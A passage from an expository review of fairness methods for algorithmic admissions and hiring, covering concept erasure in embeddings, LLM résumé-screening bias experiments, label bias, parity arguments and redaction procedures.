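A gain in accuracy is surprising because removing information can't improve the best possible predictor. Two features of the experiment may explain it. First, residuals adjust each image using the patient's recorded age, sex and race, so they add information as well as removing it. Second, Weber and colleagues trained every model for ten passes through the data without tuning, because they wanted to study the influence of the attributes rather than maximize accuracy. A model that hasn't reached its best fit can easily improve or worsen by a percent or two when its inputs change.

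They also report that after removal, age, sex and race had no influence on the predictions, with coefficients of exactly zero. This result was guaranteed because they computed the residuals for the test images from the test images themselves, and a weighted sum of such residuals can't correlate with the attributes in the same data. An admissions office that copied this step would need a whole batch of applicants at once.

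The contrast with the 17.6-point loss is probably due to how well the attributes predict a diagnosis. Older patients do have more heart and lung disease, but age, sex and race each predict a diagnosis far less well than a chest tube predicts pneumothorax.

### Identical résumés under different names

The experiments closest to hiring remove information about race and gender from a language model's internal representations while it processes a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real information technology résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or white, female or male applicant. With short, generic prompts that warned against bias, the models treated the versions almost alike. When the prompts also included a company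 description or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men.

The removal method is a relative of mean projection. A language model processes text through many layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the average lists for the two groups, rescaled it by how much each entry varies, and obtained a direction u of length one. They then changed every list v to

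v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Mean projection would set the component along u to zero, while this version sets it to the midpoint. The difference mattered in practice. Setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. To check whether the edit had harmed the models, Karvonen and Marks tested the four open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared average interview rates under the realistic prompts.

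| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but in Gemma-3 12B the edit also seems to have raised the rate for all groups. This model's average rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising white candidates' rate to match Black candidates' would add 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add 6 more. That leaves 1.5 points that bias correction can't explain. Under the generic prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no average rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

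These results can't show whether removal penalizes qualified applicants from a more qualified group. Karvonen and Marks showed the model the same résumé under every kind of name, a stricter control than assigning names at random, so the groups were equally qualified by design. When qualification rates are equal, a perfect selector would interview every group at the same rate, so equalizing the rates carries no penalty. The experiment also has no data on which candidates deserved an interview. MMLU measures whether the model can still answer questions on subjects such as chemistry and law, which is weak evidence of how well it picks network administrators.

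This method may nevertheless carry a smaller penalty in a real pool. Karvonen and Marks computed u from artificial scenarios in which only the stated or implied race and gender changed. The direction should therefore contain few differences in qualifications, unlike the difference between the averages of real female and male applicants. The approach resembles fitting an eraser to altered versions of the same documents. Testing whether real differences in experience survive the edit would require an experiment with unequal groups.

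One test left out names and added membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, and two predominantly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit also removed most of that preference. This is desirable if the college matters only as a sign of race, but if an employer has good reason to value a particular college, the edit could weaken the preference for it as well.

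*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than nondisabled ones. The advantage for women was about equal to that of one additional year of education. To the extent that education indicates quality, removing gender from a system like this should improve the quality of the candidates it selects.

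Other researchers have changed the internal signals without trying to erase them. In its credit experiments, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) adds demographic difference vectors to a model's internal state and counts how many decisions flip. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening a direction associated with expertise changes hiring rates for 111 résumés. If such a direction overlaps with the one for gender, erasing gender would also change the model's assessment of an applicant's competence. It would be sensible to test for that overlap before using erasure.

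### The price of stronger erasure

Nonlinear erasers remove more information about the protected attribute than linear ones, and have usually reduced accuracy more. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD at several settings with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier erasers that transform embeddings with a trained neural network. They tested them on the biographies, again with BERT embeddings but with a neural network as the classifier. The last column shows the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier assigns to each profession, summed over all 28 professions.

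| Embeddings | Accuracy | Typical gap in true-positive rates | Summed gap in prediction rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 768 dimensions | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| LEOPARD, 350 kept | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| LEOPARD, 250 kept | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 |
| LEOPARD, 50 kept | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.33 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.28 |

The first cut, to 350 dimensions, lowers accuracy by 7 points and closes a third of the gap in true-positive rates. Going from 350 to 50 lowers accuracy by another 19 points and closes less than half as much of the gap. Even the strongest settings leave about half of the summed gap in prediction rates. LEACE reached a typical gap of 0.084 with a 2-point loss of accuracy, though with a linear classifier that kept its old weights. An institution that can accept such a classifier may get a similar reduction with far less loss of accuracy.

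The same methods reduced accuracy much less on a dataset of 176,000 tweets. The task was to classify each tweet as happy or sad, and the protected attribute was whether it was in African-American or Standard American English. Each variety has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, so the attribute doesn't help predict the answer. KRaM reduced accuracy from 75.8 to 73.9 percent, compared with a drop of 28 points on the biographies, and the summed gap in prediction rates fell from 0.258 to 0.039. The tasks differ in other ways, since sorting tweets into two classes is easier than choosing among 28 professions, and the tweet embeddings came from a model already trained to detect sentiment. But a smaller loss would be expected here if the loss depends on how closely the attribute and the answer are linked.

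Erasers from 2026 lose less profession accuracy than earlier ones. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, Simai and colleagues' encoder kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent while reducing gender accuracy to about 56 percent, close to guessing. Obliviator, the strongest previous method in their comparison, kept profession accuracy at 56 percent, or 61 percent if it could use the profession labels during erasure. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, LEOPARD kept 65.5 percent at a similar level of gender accuracy. Newer language models give better embeddings to start from. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Simai and colleagues retained 76 percent profession accuracy at about 57 percent gender accuracy. With a small LLaMA model they retained 81 percent, but gender was still identifiable 63 percent of the time.

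Predictions fully independent of gender could not be perfectly accurate, because women and men in the collection have different professions. By an extension of Zhao and Gordon's argument, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least half the summed difference between their profession rates. If the true professions differ as much as the original predictions did, that minimum is 0.57 ÷ 2, or 28.5 points, so even the best possible classifier would get about one biography in seven wrong. This would cap accuracy at about 86 percent, which is still above the 80 percent that BERT embeddings give without erasure, so the cap doesn't explain losses of 20 points or more. Much of that loss probably came from removing more information than independence requires, which better methods can avoid.

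### What makes the cost large or small

The table puts the main results side by side. AUC and accuracy are different measures, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Task and source | Link between attribute and answer | Scorer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professions, *LEACE* | Varies by profession | Linear, old weights | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Professions, *LEACE* | Varies by profession | Linear, refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% |
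| Professions, Saillenfest and Lemberger, 250 dimensions | Varies by profession | Neural network | 79.5% | 70.1% |
| Tweets, KRaM in Saillenfest and Lemberger | None, by design | Neural network | 75.8% | 73.9% |
| Pneumothorax, He and colleagues | Very strong | Linear, refitted | AUC 90.7% | AUC 73.1% |
| Pneumothorax, He and colleagues | Very strong | Neural network | AUC 91.8% | AUC 89.7% |
| Chest diagnoses, Weber and colleagues | Varies by attribute | Linear, refitted | – | AUC −1.39% to +1.83% |
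| General knowledge, Karvonen and Marks | Not applicable | Language model | 73.2–79.9% | 69.5–79.8% |

The number of directions removed is a poor guide to the loss in performance. Removing just one ruined the linear pneumothorax scorer. Belrose and colleagues found something similar when they erased grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Removing grammar did so much damage because it is essential for predicting the next word. The erasure method can also matter a good deal. An older eraser that doesn't correct for correlations between the entries raised the error to 3.24.

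None of these experiments varies how selective the decision is, and accuracy and AUC can't reveal its effect. Consider again the pool in which equal averages give women a handicap of 0.3 standard deviations. The scorer's overall AUC falls from 85.6 to 84.3 percent, however many places there are. The effect on qualified women depends heavily on the number of places:

| Places | Qualified women admitted without the handicap | With the handicap | Reduction |
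|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 232 | 218 | 6% |
| 200 | 110 | 95 | 14% |
| 50 | 29 | 23 | 22% |

In a program with 50 places, a loss of 1.3 points accompanies the loss of more than a fifth of the qualified women, although a 1.3-point loss would look negligible in any of the studies above.

The average quality of the people selected can be just as uninformative. In *The Price of Diversity*, Bandi and Bertsimas (2021) studied parole decisions, admissions to the bar and lending. Their method changes some of the past decisions in the training data, without erasing any attributes, so that a new model selects groups at similar rates. It chooses the changes that make the data easiest to fit. They conclude that the "price of diversity" is low and sometimes negative, meaning that the selected group may even improve. But the method limits how far the average of chosen merit measures, such as law school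 grades, may move among those marked as successful. A small loss on those measures therefore partly reflects a limit that the user sets in advance. The average can also stay stable when many applicants near the cutoff are replaced by others, as the earlier example of parity with 200 places showed.

An institution can measure the effect on its own qualified applicants more directly by ranking a past pool with and without erasure, applying its real cutoff to both rankings, and counting the qualified people admitted from each group. Isley and colleagues' data would allow this test, with the officers' scores as the measure of quality and the top fifth as the admitted class. The count would only be as accurate as those scores. If officers underrated women, it would show some applicants losing a deserved place who never had the stronger claim, and it would miss some who did.

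## When the training labels are biased

Removing gender can make selection more accurate if the past scores favored one gender. A scorer learns to repeat an unfair deduction for women only if it can identify them from their documents. But removal also erases any real difference between the groups, so whether accuracy improves depends on how large the bias is compared with that difference.

### Adding a known bias to real scores

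To measure the effect of biased labels, Isley and colleagues added a bias of known size to the officers' scores, which they treated as the truth:

biased score = true score + Z for men

biased score = true score − Z for women

They drew Z separately for each applicant from a normal distribution with average b and standard deviation 1. By varying b from 0 to 2.5, they shifted the average gap between men and women by 2b, or up to 5 points, in men's favor. That is a very large bias, since most applicants score between 10 and 17.

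They then trained the scorer on the biased scores, without a gender field, and admitted the top 20 percent. As b rose, the share of women in the admitted class fell steeply, reaching nearly zero at b = 2.5. The class's average true score also fell, because less qualified men took places from more qualified women.

### How much of the bias a scorer inherits

In Proposition 2, Isley and colleagues derive how much bias passes from the labels to the scorer. Let Y be the true score, B the added bias, R the embedding, and π the probability that the applicant is a man given R.

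1. A scorer that predicts the biased labels as well as the embedding allows gives each applicant the score E[Y | R] + E[B | R], which is the best guess of the true score plus the best guess of the bias.
2. The bias averages b for men and −b for women and depends on nothing else about the applicant. The best guess of it is therefore π·b − (1 − π)·b = b(2π − 1).
3. Now take a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of the same application. The scorer's guesses of the bias differ by 2b times the difference in π between the two versions.

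Averaging over all applications gives

gap between versions = baseline gap + 2b × (average π of male versions − average π of female versions)

The baseline gap is the gap that a scorer trained on the true scores would show. In the admissions data, changing the gender cues moved π by 91.2 percentage points on average, so the scorer reproduced nearly all of the bias. The baseline was −0.67, so a scorer trained on the true scores favored female-presenting versions.

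| Male advantage b | Shift in the labels, 2b | Gap between versions, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 3.89 |

The gaps that Isley and colleagues measured match the formula almost perfectly.

If the embedding is fully independent of gender, π is the same for everyone and the scorer inherits none of the bias. If removal is only partial, the scorer inherits some of it. Isley and colleagues' edited documents, for example, still predicted gender with an AUC of 81.2 percent. With equal numbers of women and men and normally distributed gender predictions, roughly 30 percent of the bias would carry over to the average gap between real women and men. An audit that swaps names and pronouns would detect none of this, because the editing turns both versions of an application into the same text and they get the same score. The scorer would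 still give women lower scores because of subtler cues.

### When equal averages are closer to the truth

Let g be men's true average score minus women's. The gap in the biased labels is g + 2b, which is wrong by 2b. Removing gender makes the gap zero, which is wrong by |g|. Removal therefore brings the gap closer to the truth than the biased labels do when 2b is larger than |g|, whichever group is truly ahead (the author's own derivation).

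The following table shows the rule applied to 500 women and 500 men competing for 200 places. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The scorer ranks applicants perfectly within each gender but reproduces the full bias in the training labels.

| True gap | Bias toward men, 2b | Gap in the labels | Women admitted by true quality | By biased labels | After removal |
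|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women ahead by 0.5 | 0.2 | Women ahead by 0.3 | 134 | 121 | 100 |
| Women ahead by 0.5 | 0.8 | Men ahead by 0.3 | 134 | 79 | 100 |
| Men ahead by 0.5 | 0.2 | Men ahead by 0.7 | 66 | 53 | 100 |
| Men ahead by 0.5 | 0.8 | Men ahead by 1.3 | 66 | 23 | 100 |

In the second and fourth rows, where 2b is larger than 0.5, removal brings the number of women closer to what true quality would give. In the other two rows it moves the number further away.

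An institution knows neither g nor b, but it knows their combined effect, which is the gap in its recorded scores. If that gap favors men, removal helps when bias accounts for more than half of it. If the gap favors women even though the officers were biased against them, removal always makes matters worse, because women's true lead is larger than the recorded one.

A theorem by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, leads to the same rule through a different argument. They compare two models that predict a proxy label, one of which has an extra input. That input improves predictions of the proxy but can worsen predictions of the true outcome. In their main example, courts want to predict offending but have only arrest records. Police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, so a person's neighborhood helps predict arrests.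 If neighborhood has little to do with offending, a model that leaves it out predicts offending better.

Taking gender as the extra input, and assuming that the true gap g is the same for all applicants who are alike on the other inputs, their Theorem 1 gives

increase in squared error from including gender = v(4b² − g²)

where v measures how much of the variation in gender the other inputs leave unexplained. The increase is positive exactly when 2b exceeds the size of g. The squares also show how the stakes grow. If the bias is three times the true gap, including gender adds eight times as much error as it would save if the labels were unbiased.

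The rule's most serious omission is that it ignores how well the scorer ranks applicants of the same gender. Erasure can worsen that ranking. On the chest X-rays, for example, the linear scorer lost nearly 5 points of AUC within the groups. After erasure, a scorer can therefore select the right number of women for the class but the wrong individuals.

The rule also assumes that bias lowers every woman's score by the same amount, but Isley and colleagues give an example of another kind of bias. If women do more public service, officers biased against women may give public service too little credit. A scorer trained on their labels learns to undervalue public service for both women and men. Equalizing the averages would raise women's scores as a group, but women with a strong record of service would still rank too low among women.

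### Missing information can look like bias

The baseline gap of −0.67 arose with no added bias at all. Isley and colleagues explain how this can happen in their Proposition 3, which applies to linear scorers:

gap between versions = s·α

Here s is the average change in the embedding when the gender cues switch from female to male, and α is the list of weights that best predicts the true scores. The gap is zero only if this change has no net effect on the weighted sum. The weights depend on which relevant facts the embedding leaves out.

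Suppose officers fairly reward public service, which earns women 0.67 points more than men on average, but the embedding doesn't capture it. The regression can't reward service directly, but it can predict the scores better by giving 0.67 points to anyone whose documents look female, since such applicants have done more service on average. If the pronouns in a man's documents are then changed from "he" to "she", he gains 0.67 points without having done any additional service. Economists call this omitted variable bias.

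This would explain why the gap in the admissions data practically vanished once the scorer had more information about applicants' records.

Removing gender in such a case takes away the scorer's only clue, though a crude one, to women's public service, so the scorer underrates women as a group. Without label bias, 2b is zero, so the rule never favors removal when the groups truly differ. Adding the missing information about service scores everyone more accurately, since it also gives credit to men who did public service and withholds it from women who didn't.

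Both problems can occur together, as they did whenever Isley and colleagues added bias. According to the formula, the added bias cancels the baseline advantage for women at a break-even point of b = 0.37. Below that point, the scorer still favors women, though by less than their records justify, and removal would eliminate the remaining advantage. Above it, the scorer favors men, and removal would help. This estimate covers only the effect of gender cues on average scores, so the actual break-even point for an orthogonalized scorer could be quite different.

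### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, the best-known example of biased hiring software, marked down résumés with terms such as "women's", but the cause of the penalty is disputed. The usual explanation, which Isley and colleagues gave in an earlier draft of their paper, is that Amazon's past hiring favored men and the tool learned to do the same. In the later version, they point out that missing information could have produced the same penalty.

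For that to be true, the men in Amazon's data must have had more of some job-relevant quality that the tool couldn't detect in résumés, perhaps experience with a particular technology. The word "women's" would then have indicated less experience, just as female pronouns indicated better records in the admissions data.

Zhu and Ryzhov (2022), in *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*, offer a third interpretation of the case. They report that the tool favored features more common on men's résumés. They consider this a problem even if those features predict performance, because any decision correlated with gender disadvantages women as a group.

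The explanations call for different remedies. If past hiring was biased, removing gender from the résumés would have corrected the tool, at least in part. If information was missing, removing gender would have stopped the penalty for listing a women's chess club but made the tool less accurate, and Amazon should have collected better information. Telling which explanation is right would take evidence about how good the applicants were, since either one could have led the tool to penalize the word "women's".

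### Whether parity is the right target

People who disagree about parity often disagree about what the gap in the records means. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes this disagreement using three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities that a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what an institution can measure, such as grades or answers to a survey about perseverance. The decision space contains the outcomes.

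Friedler and colleagues describe two views of applicants' records. On the first, "what you see is what you get", the records are essentially accurate, so an institution can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly and should accept whatever gap between groups results. On the second, "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter, so a gap in the records comes from unequal measurement. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

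They prove that if the groups really are equal, treating them equally as groups, as parity does, guarantees a process that doesn't discriminate. They add that parity discriminates against the better-performing group if the groups really differ. In the rule above, "we're all equal" sets g to zero and "what you see is what you get" sets b to zero, so anyone who adopts either assumption has already decided whether removal helps.

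*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) concludes that this is also the real issue in debates over whether to compare groups or individuals. Someone who believes that a given score is harder for one group to achieve can account for that when comparing individuals as easily as when comparing groups.

Friedler and colleagues' second view also has a moral version, which holds that a decision should disregard differences that come from circumstances outside applicants' control. This is close to the earlier defense of parity as compensation. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related position, that groups are equal in potential. The moral version doesn't depend on b. A university that uses admissions to offset unequal schooling isn't trying to estimate current ability, so errors in estimating it don't count against parity.

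Zhu and Ryzhov argue for parity in hiring because unequal schools and badly designed tests lower some groups' scores, and ranking everyone by predicted performance preserves those disadvantages. Competition then magnifies them. Zhu and Ryzhov prove that when many people apply for one job, the groups' shares at the very top of the distribution determine who gets it. If one group's scores vary slightly less than the other's around the same average, its chance of getting the job approaches zero as the number of applicants grows. They therefore design a hiring policy that gives both groups equal chances and, subject to that, picks the best performers. In tests that included data on more than 20,000 law students, requiring equal chances often reduced performance very little.

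Zhu and Ryzhov's argument supports parity as a way to share opportunities, but not as a correction of mistaken scores. In their model, predicted performance equals actual expected performance, and the protected attribute has no effect of its own. The applicant whom parity passes over would therefore, on average, have done the job better than the one selected. People who think measured qualifications should count can accept everything Zhu and Ryzhov say about schools and still object to the employer putting the burden on this applicant.

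Parity may also change how well qualified applicants become. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, model applicants who choose how much effort to put into improving their qualifications, where effort is more burdensome for some groups than for others. When the reward for selection is large, parity usually leads the group with fewer places to try harder and the other group to try less. The people selected are better qualified on average than without parity in some cases, and worse in others. In their model, parity can't raise that average if qualifications are fixed. An institution would need to know how burdensome effort is for each group before it could count on parity improving its selections.

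### What models of biased data show about parity

A fairness constraint usually reduces accuracy as measured on the training data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask whether it can improve accuracy on the truth when those data are biased. In their model, two groups have the same qualification rate, but the data misrepresent one of them in two ways:

- some of that group's applicants are missing from the data, and the qualified may be missing more often than the unqualified
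- labelers record a share ν of its qualified applicants as unqualified

Training then selects the most accurate classifier on the biased data, subject to a fairness constraint. If that constraint is equal opportunity, this recovers the best possible classifier under fairly mild conditions. For example, it is enough that the mistreated group makes up at most a third of the data and the best classifier errs less than a quarter of the time. The method then works for any ν below 100 percent and however many applicants are missing, as long as some remain. Rejecting everyone in the mistreated group would match its labels, but the constraint would then require rejecting everyone in the other group too, whose labels are correct.

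Blum and Stangl judge parity inadequate. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified women are missing from the data. Only a third of the remaining women are qualified, so a perfect classifier selects a third of the women in the data and half of the men, which violates parity. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) similarly prove in *How to be fair?* that even if two groups were originally equal, missing data on one of them can make the correct model fail a parity test on the remaining data. An eraser fitted to such data would equalize averages that ought to differ.

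But parity does better when the only problem is biased labels. Nobody is missing, so a classifier that selects half of each group in reality also selects half of each group in the data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive exact conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier. With no missing applicants, these reduce to

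2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

where r is the mistreated group's share of the data and η is the error rate of the best classifier. The condition for equal opportunity reduces to the same formula. With groups of equal size and η = 10 percent, both constraints succeed as long as labelers wrongly reject fewer than about 89 percent of the qualified women. Blum and Stangl's negative verdict on parity therefore applies to missing data, and not to label bias alone.

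These results support parity only where one would expect it to work, because Blum and Stangl assume equal qualification rates across groups. Their best classifier may also use a different rule for each group. Orthogonalization enforces approximate parity by removing the group information that such a classifier needs, so it may not recover the best classifier even when a parity constraint would.

Even when two groups are equally able, requiring representation doesn't always improve the quality of the candidates selected. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. In their model, both groups have the same distribution of future achievement, with a few people achieving far more than the rest. A hiring committee divides its estimate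 of each minority candidate's future achievement by a factor β and then chooses finalists.

Kleinberg and Raghavan give an exact formula for when the rule raises the finalists' expected achievement. With two finalists and a distribution in which doubling an achievement level cuts the number of people above it to a quarter, it gives these thresholds.

| Minority candidates per majority candidate | The rule raises quality if β exceeds |
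|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.85 |
| 1/2 | about 2.9 |
| 1/4 | never |

When bias is weak, a committee that picks two majority candidates is often right, and the rule then replaces a better candidate with a worse one. If there are a quarter as many minority candidates as majority candidates, the rule reserves half of the places for a fifth of the pool, which is more than even a very biased committee's mistakes can justify. Orthogonalization is less rigid because it equalizes the groups' chances without reserving a place in any particular year. If the pool is large and the groups are equally able, accurate selection would also give them equal chances.

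### Telling biased labels from a real gap

The records can sometimes rule out the theory that two groups are equal and only the labels differ. Favier and colleagues show how with an example of 63 men and 37 women, in which labelers approved 71 percent of the men and 27 percent of the women.

| Approved | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 75% | 100% |
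| Women | 0% | 50% | 67% |

If labelers had wrongly approved or rejected men at random, some men with bachelor's degrees would have been approved or some with doctorates rejected. Neither happened, so the men's true rate is 71 percent. Labelers approved two thirds of women with doctorates, so they wrongly rejected at most a third of qualified women. The women's true rate is therefore at most 27 ÷ ⅔, or about 41 percent, which means label bias can't explain the whole gap between men and women.

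The table fits a mixture of bias and a real difference. Women's approval rate is two thirds of men's at every level, as it would be if women and men with the same degree were equally qualified and labelers wrongly rejected a third of the qualified women. The true gap would then be 31 points and bias would add 14, so equal rates would be further from the truth than the biased labels. The test assumes that labelers' mistakes depend only on an applicant's group and true qualification. It also needs reliable approval rates for each type of applicant, but with only 37 women, these rates are rough. In a second example from Favier and colleagues, the records are consistent with the groups being equal but don't prove it.

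Hiring history alone is less useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate a committee's bias from the number of minority candidates it has hired over the years. But their method assumes that the groups have equal ability, so any shortfall in minority hires counts as bias.

An audit of the officers provides more direct evidence. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal received fewer callbacks than those with names such as Emily and Greg. A university could send male-presenting and female-presenting versions of each of a set of past applications to different officers. The average difference in their scores estimates 2b. Suppose men's recorded average is 0.6 points higher than women's. If the audit difference is 0.4 points in men's favor, the true gap is about 0.2 points and removal helps. If the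 audit difference is 0.2, the true gap is about 0.4 and removal hurts. When two officers' scores for the same application typically differ by 1.5 points, the audit needs about 225 pairs for a standard error of 0.1.

The audit has to test the officers rather than the scorer, because the scorer in the admissions study treated the two versions differently even though it had learned from unbiased labels. Officers may use gender as a clue to something missing from the file, in which case the audit would overstate their error. Giving some officers fuller files would show whether the difference in how they treat the two versions shrinks.

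Blind regrading is a simpler alternative. New officers score a sample of past applications without names, pronouns or other obvious cues, and the university checks whether the gap between men's and women's scores shrinks. Any reduction probably reflects bias in the original scores. The remaining gap may still be partly bias, since officers can guess gender from other details or undervalue activities that women do more often. Regrading also can't correct bias that entered the file earlier, for example through a recommender who praised a man's brilliance and a woman's diligence for the same work.

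Later performance is closest to the quality that institutions care about. Favier and colleagues cite an American health care algorithm that used patients' medical costs to estimate their needs. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score, because less money had been spent on them for the same needs. An admissions office could similarly check whether women earn better grades than men who received the same score from admissions officers.

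Such a comparison covers only the applicants who were admitted, and grades or supervisors' ratings can be biased too. Random error in the original scores can also look like bias. Suppose officers are fair, 70 percent of the variation in their scores within each group reflects true quality, and women's true quality is one point higher on average. An unusually high score is partly luck, so the best estimate of an applicant's quality lies between the recorded score and the group's average. Women will then outperform men with the same recorded score by 0.3 points on average, even though the officers are fair.

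## Procedures that keep real differences in qualification

Orthogonalization removes the average difference between women's and men's documents, whether that difference comes from pronouns or from experience. Several other procedures are meant to remove only the influence of gender itself, so that the group with more qualified applicants can still receive more places. They apply at different stages, from the text of the documents to the final cutoff, and most depend on how reliable the institution's past scores are.

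### Erasing gender separately among the qualified and the unqualified

Conditional erasure removes the difference between qualified women and qualified men, and the difference between unqualified women and unqualified men. It leaves the difference between qualified and unqualified people in place. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that does this, called TC-LEACE (for "task-conditional"):

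r(x) = x − W⁺P_C W(x − m)

Only the projection P_C is new. In LEACE, the projection picks out one direction, the whitened difference between all women and all men. P_C picks out the plane that contains two whitened differences between women and men, one for each level of qualification.

1. Take a past pool with a recorded gender and a recorded qualification for every applicant.
2. Subtract the men's average embedding from the women's, once among the qualified and once among the unqualified.
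3. Whiten both differences and project out the plane they span.
4. Apply the resulting formula to every new applicant. This step requires neither gender nor qualification.

On the data used for fitting, every linear score then has the same average for qualified women as for qualified men, and the same average for unqualified women as for unqualified men. The groups' overall averages can still differ, so the more qualified group avoids the handicap that LEACE creates.

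In the two-number example, suppose women's lead in experience exists only because more of the women are qualified. Women and men then differ only in wording, both among the qualified and among the unqualified. Conditional erasure removes the wording, so the woman and the man with experience 2 get identical embeddings, whereas mean projection put the man ahead.

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on their chest X-rays, where pneumothorax stands in for being qualified and a chest tube for group membership. The attacks in the table use a linear model or a neural network, whichever did better on separate validation data.

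| AUC with RAD-DINO embeddings | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scorer detects pneumothorax | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Neural network detects pneumothorax | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Attack detects the tube, same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Attack detects the tube, all patients | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |

The linear scorer's AUC fell by 0.042 with TC-LEACE, against 0.176 with LEACE. Results for the other two image models were similar. The improvement was greatest where LEACE had done the most damage, in comparisons between patients who had both a pneumothorax and a tube and patients who had neither. The scorer ranked the first group higher 88.7 percent of the time after TC-LEACE and 61.4 percent after LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, TC-LEACE did not reveal noticeably more about the tube than LEACE did. TC-LEACE is designed to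 keep the link between tube and diagnosis, so an auditor who tested only the whole pool would wrongly conclude that it leaks more.

TC-LEACE helps more when the attribute and the qualification are strongly linked. Among the third of the celebrity-photograph pairs with the strongest link, it removed about two thirds of the linear scorer's loss on cross-group comparisons. Where the link was weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the reduction in that loss failed the statistical test that He and colleagues had set in advance.

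TC-LEACE also needs enough people in all four combinations of group and qualification. A study by He and colleagues set a minimum of 50 for each combination, but even about 100 patients with a tube but no pneumothorax gave only a rough estimate of a direction with 768 entries. A neural-network scorer can still use group information that TC-LEACE leaves in the embeddings, as it can with LEACE. Equal average scores for qualified women and qualified men don't guarantee equal true-positive rates if the spread of scores differs between the two groups.

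Admissions scores fall on a scale, so admissions offices also have to decide where "qualified" begins. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality, women average 0.25, men average −0.25, and anyone above zero counts as qualified. The qualified women then average 0.896 and the qualified men 0.714. Conditional erasure would remove this difference of 0.18 as gender information, along with the same difference among the unqualified, so roughly a third of the real gap between women and men would disappear. Dividing applicants into more bands would preserve more of the gap, but each band needs its own large sample.

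The most serious weakness of TC-LEACE is its dependence on accurate records of who is qualified. Suppose officers wrongly record 100 of the 300 qualified women as unqualified. The records then list 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men. Because the recorded rates are equal, TC-LEACE makes women's and men's averages equal across the whole pool, just as LEACE does, and qualified women bear the handicap again. If officers overlook 150 qualified women, TC-LEACE preserves a lead for men that doesn't exist.

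An institution that distrusts its labels can instead condition on a feature it considers legitimate, such as income in Ghassemi and colleagues' example of a loan program. Their goal is conditional demographic parity, which means treating women and men equally at each level of that feature. Correcting each level separately works if there are few levels, but if there are many, each contains too few people. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore train a single model on all the data and penalize it for differences between women's and men's score distributions at each level. The trained model doesn't need a new applicant's gender. But someone still has to choose the feature, and if women are stronger in some relevant way that it doesn't measure, the penalty also reduces the resulting difference in scores.

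### Redacting the documents

Redaction removes gender cues from the text before it is embedded. Isley and colleagues edited the text with language models, with more checks than a simple pronoun search requires.

1. One model copies each document and marks every explicit cue to the applicant's gender, such as a pronoun, a title or a sorority, along with a neutral alternative. It also marks names, email addresses and social media handles.
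2. A different model looks for cues that the first one missed, while ordinary software checks that the text outside the marks is unchanged.
3. The first model repairs the errors, and the checks start again. The researchers repeated this until fewer than 0.005 percent of the files had unresolved problems, which they then reviewed by hand.
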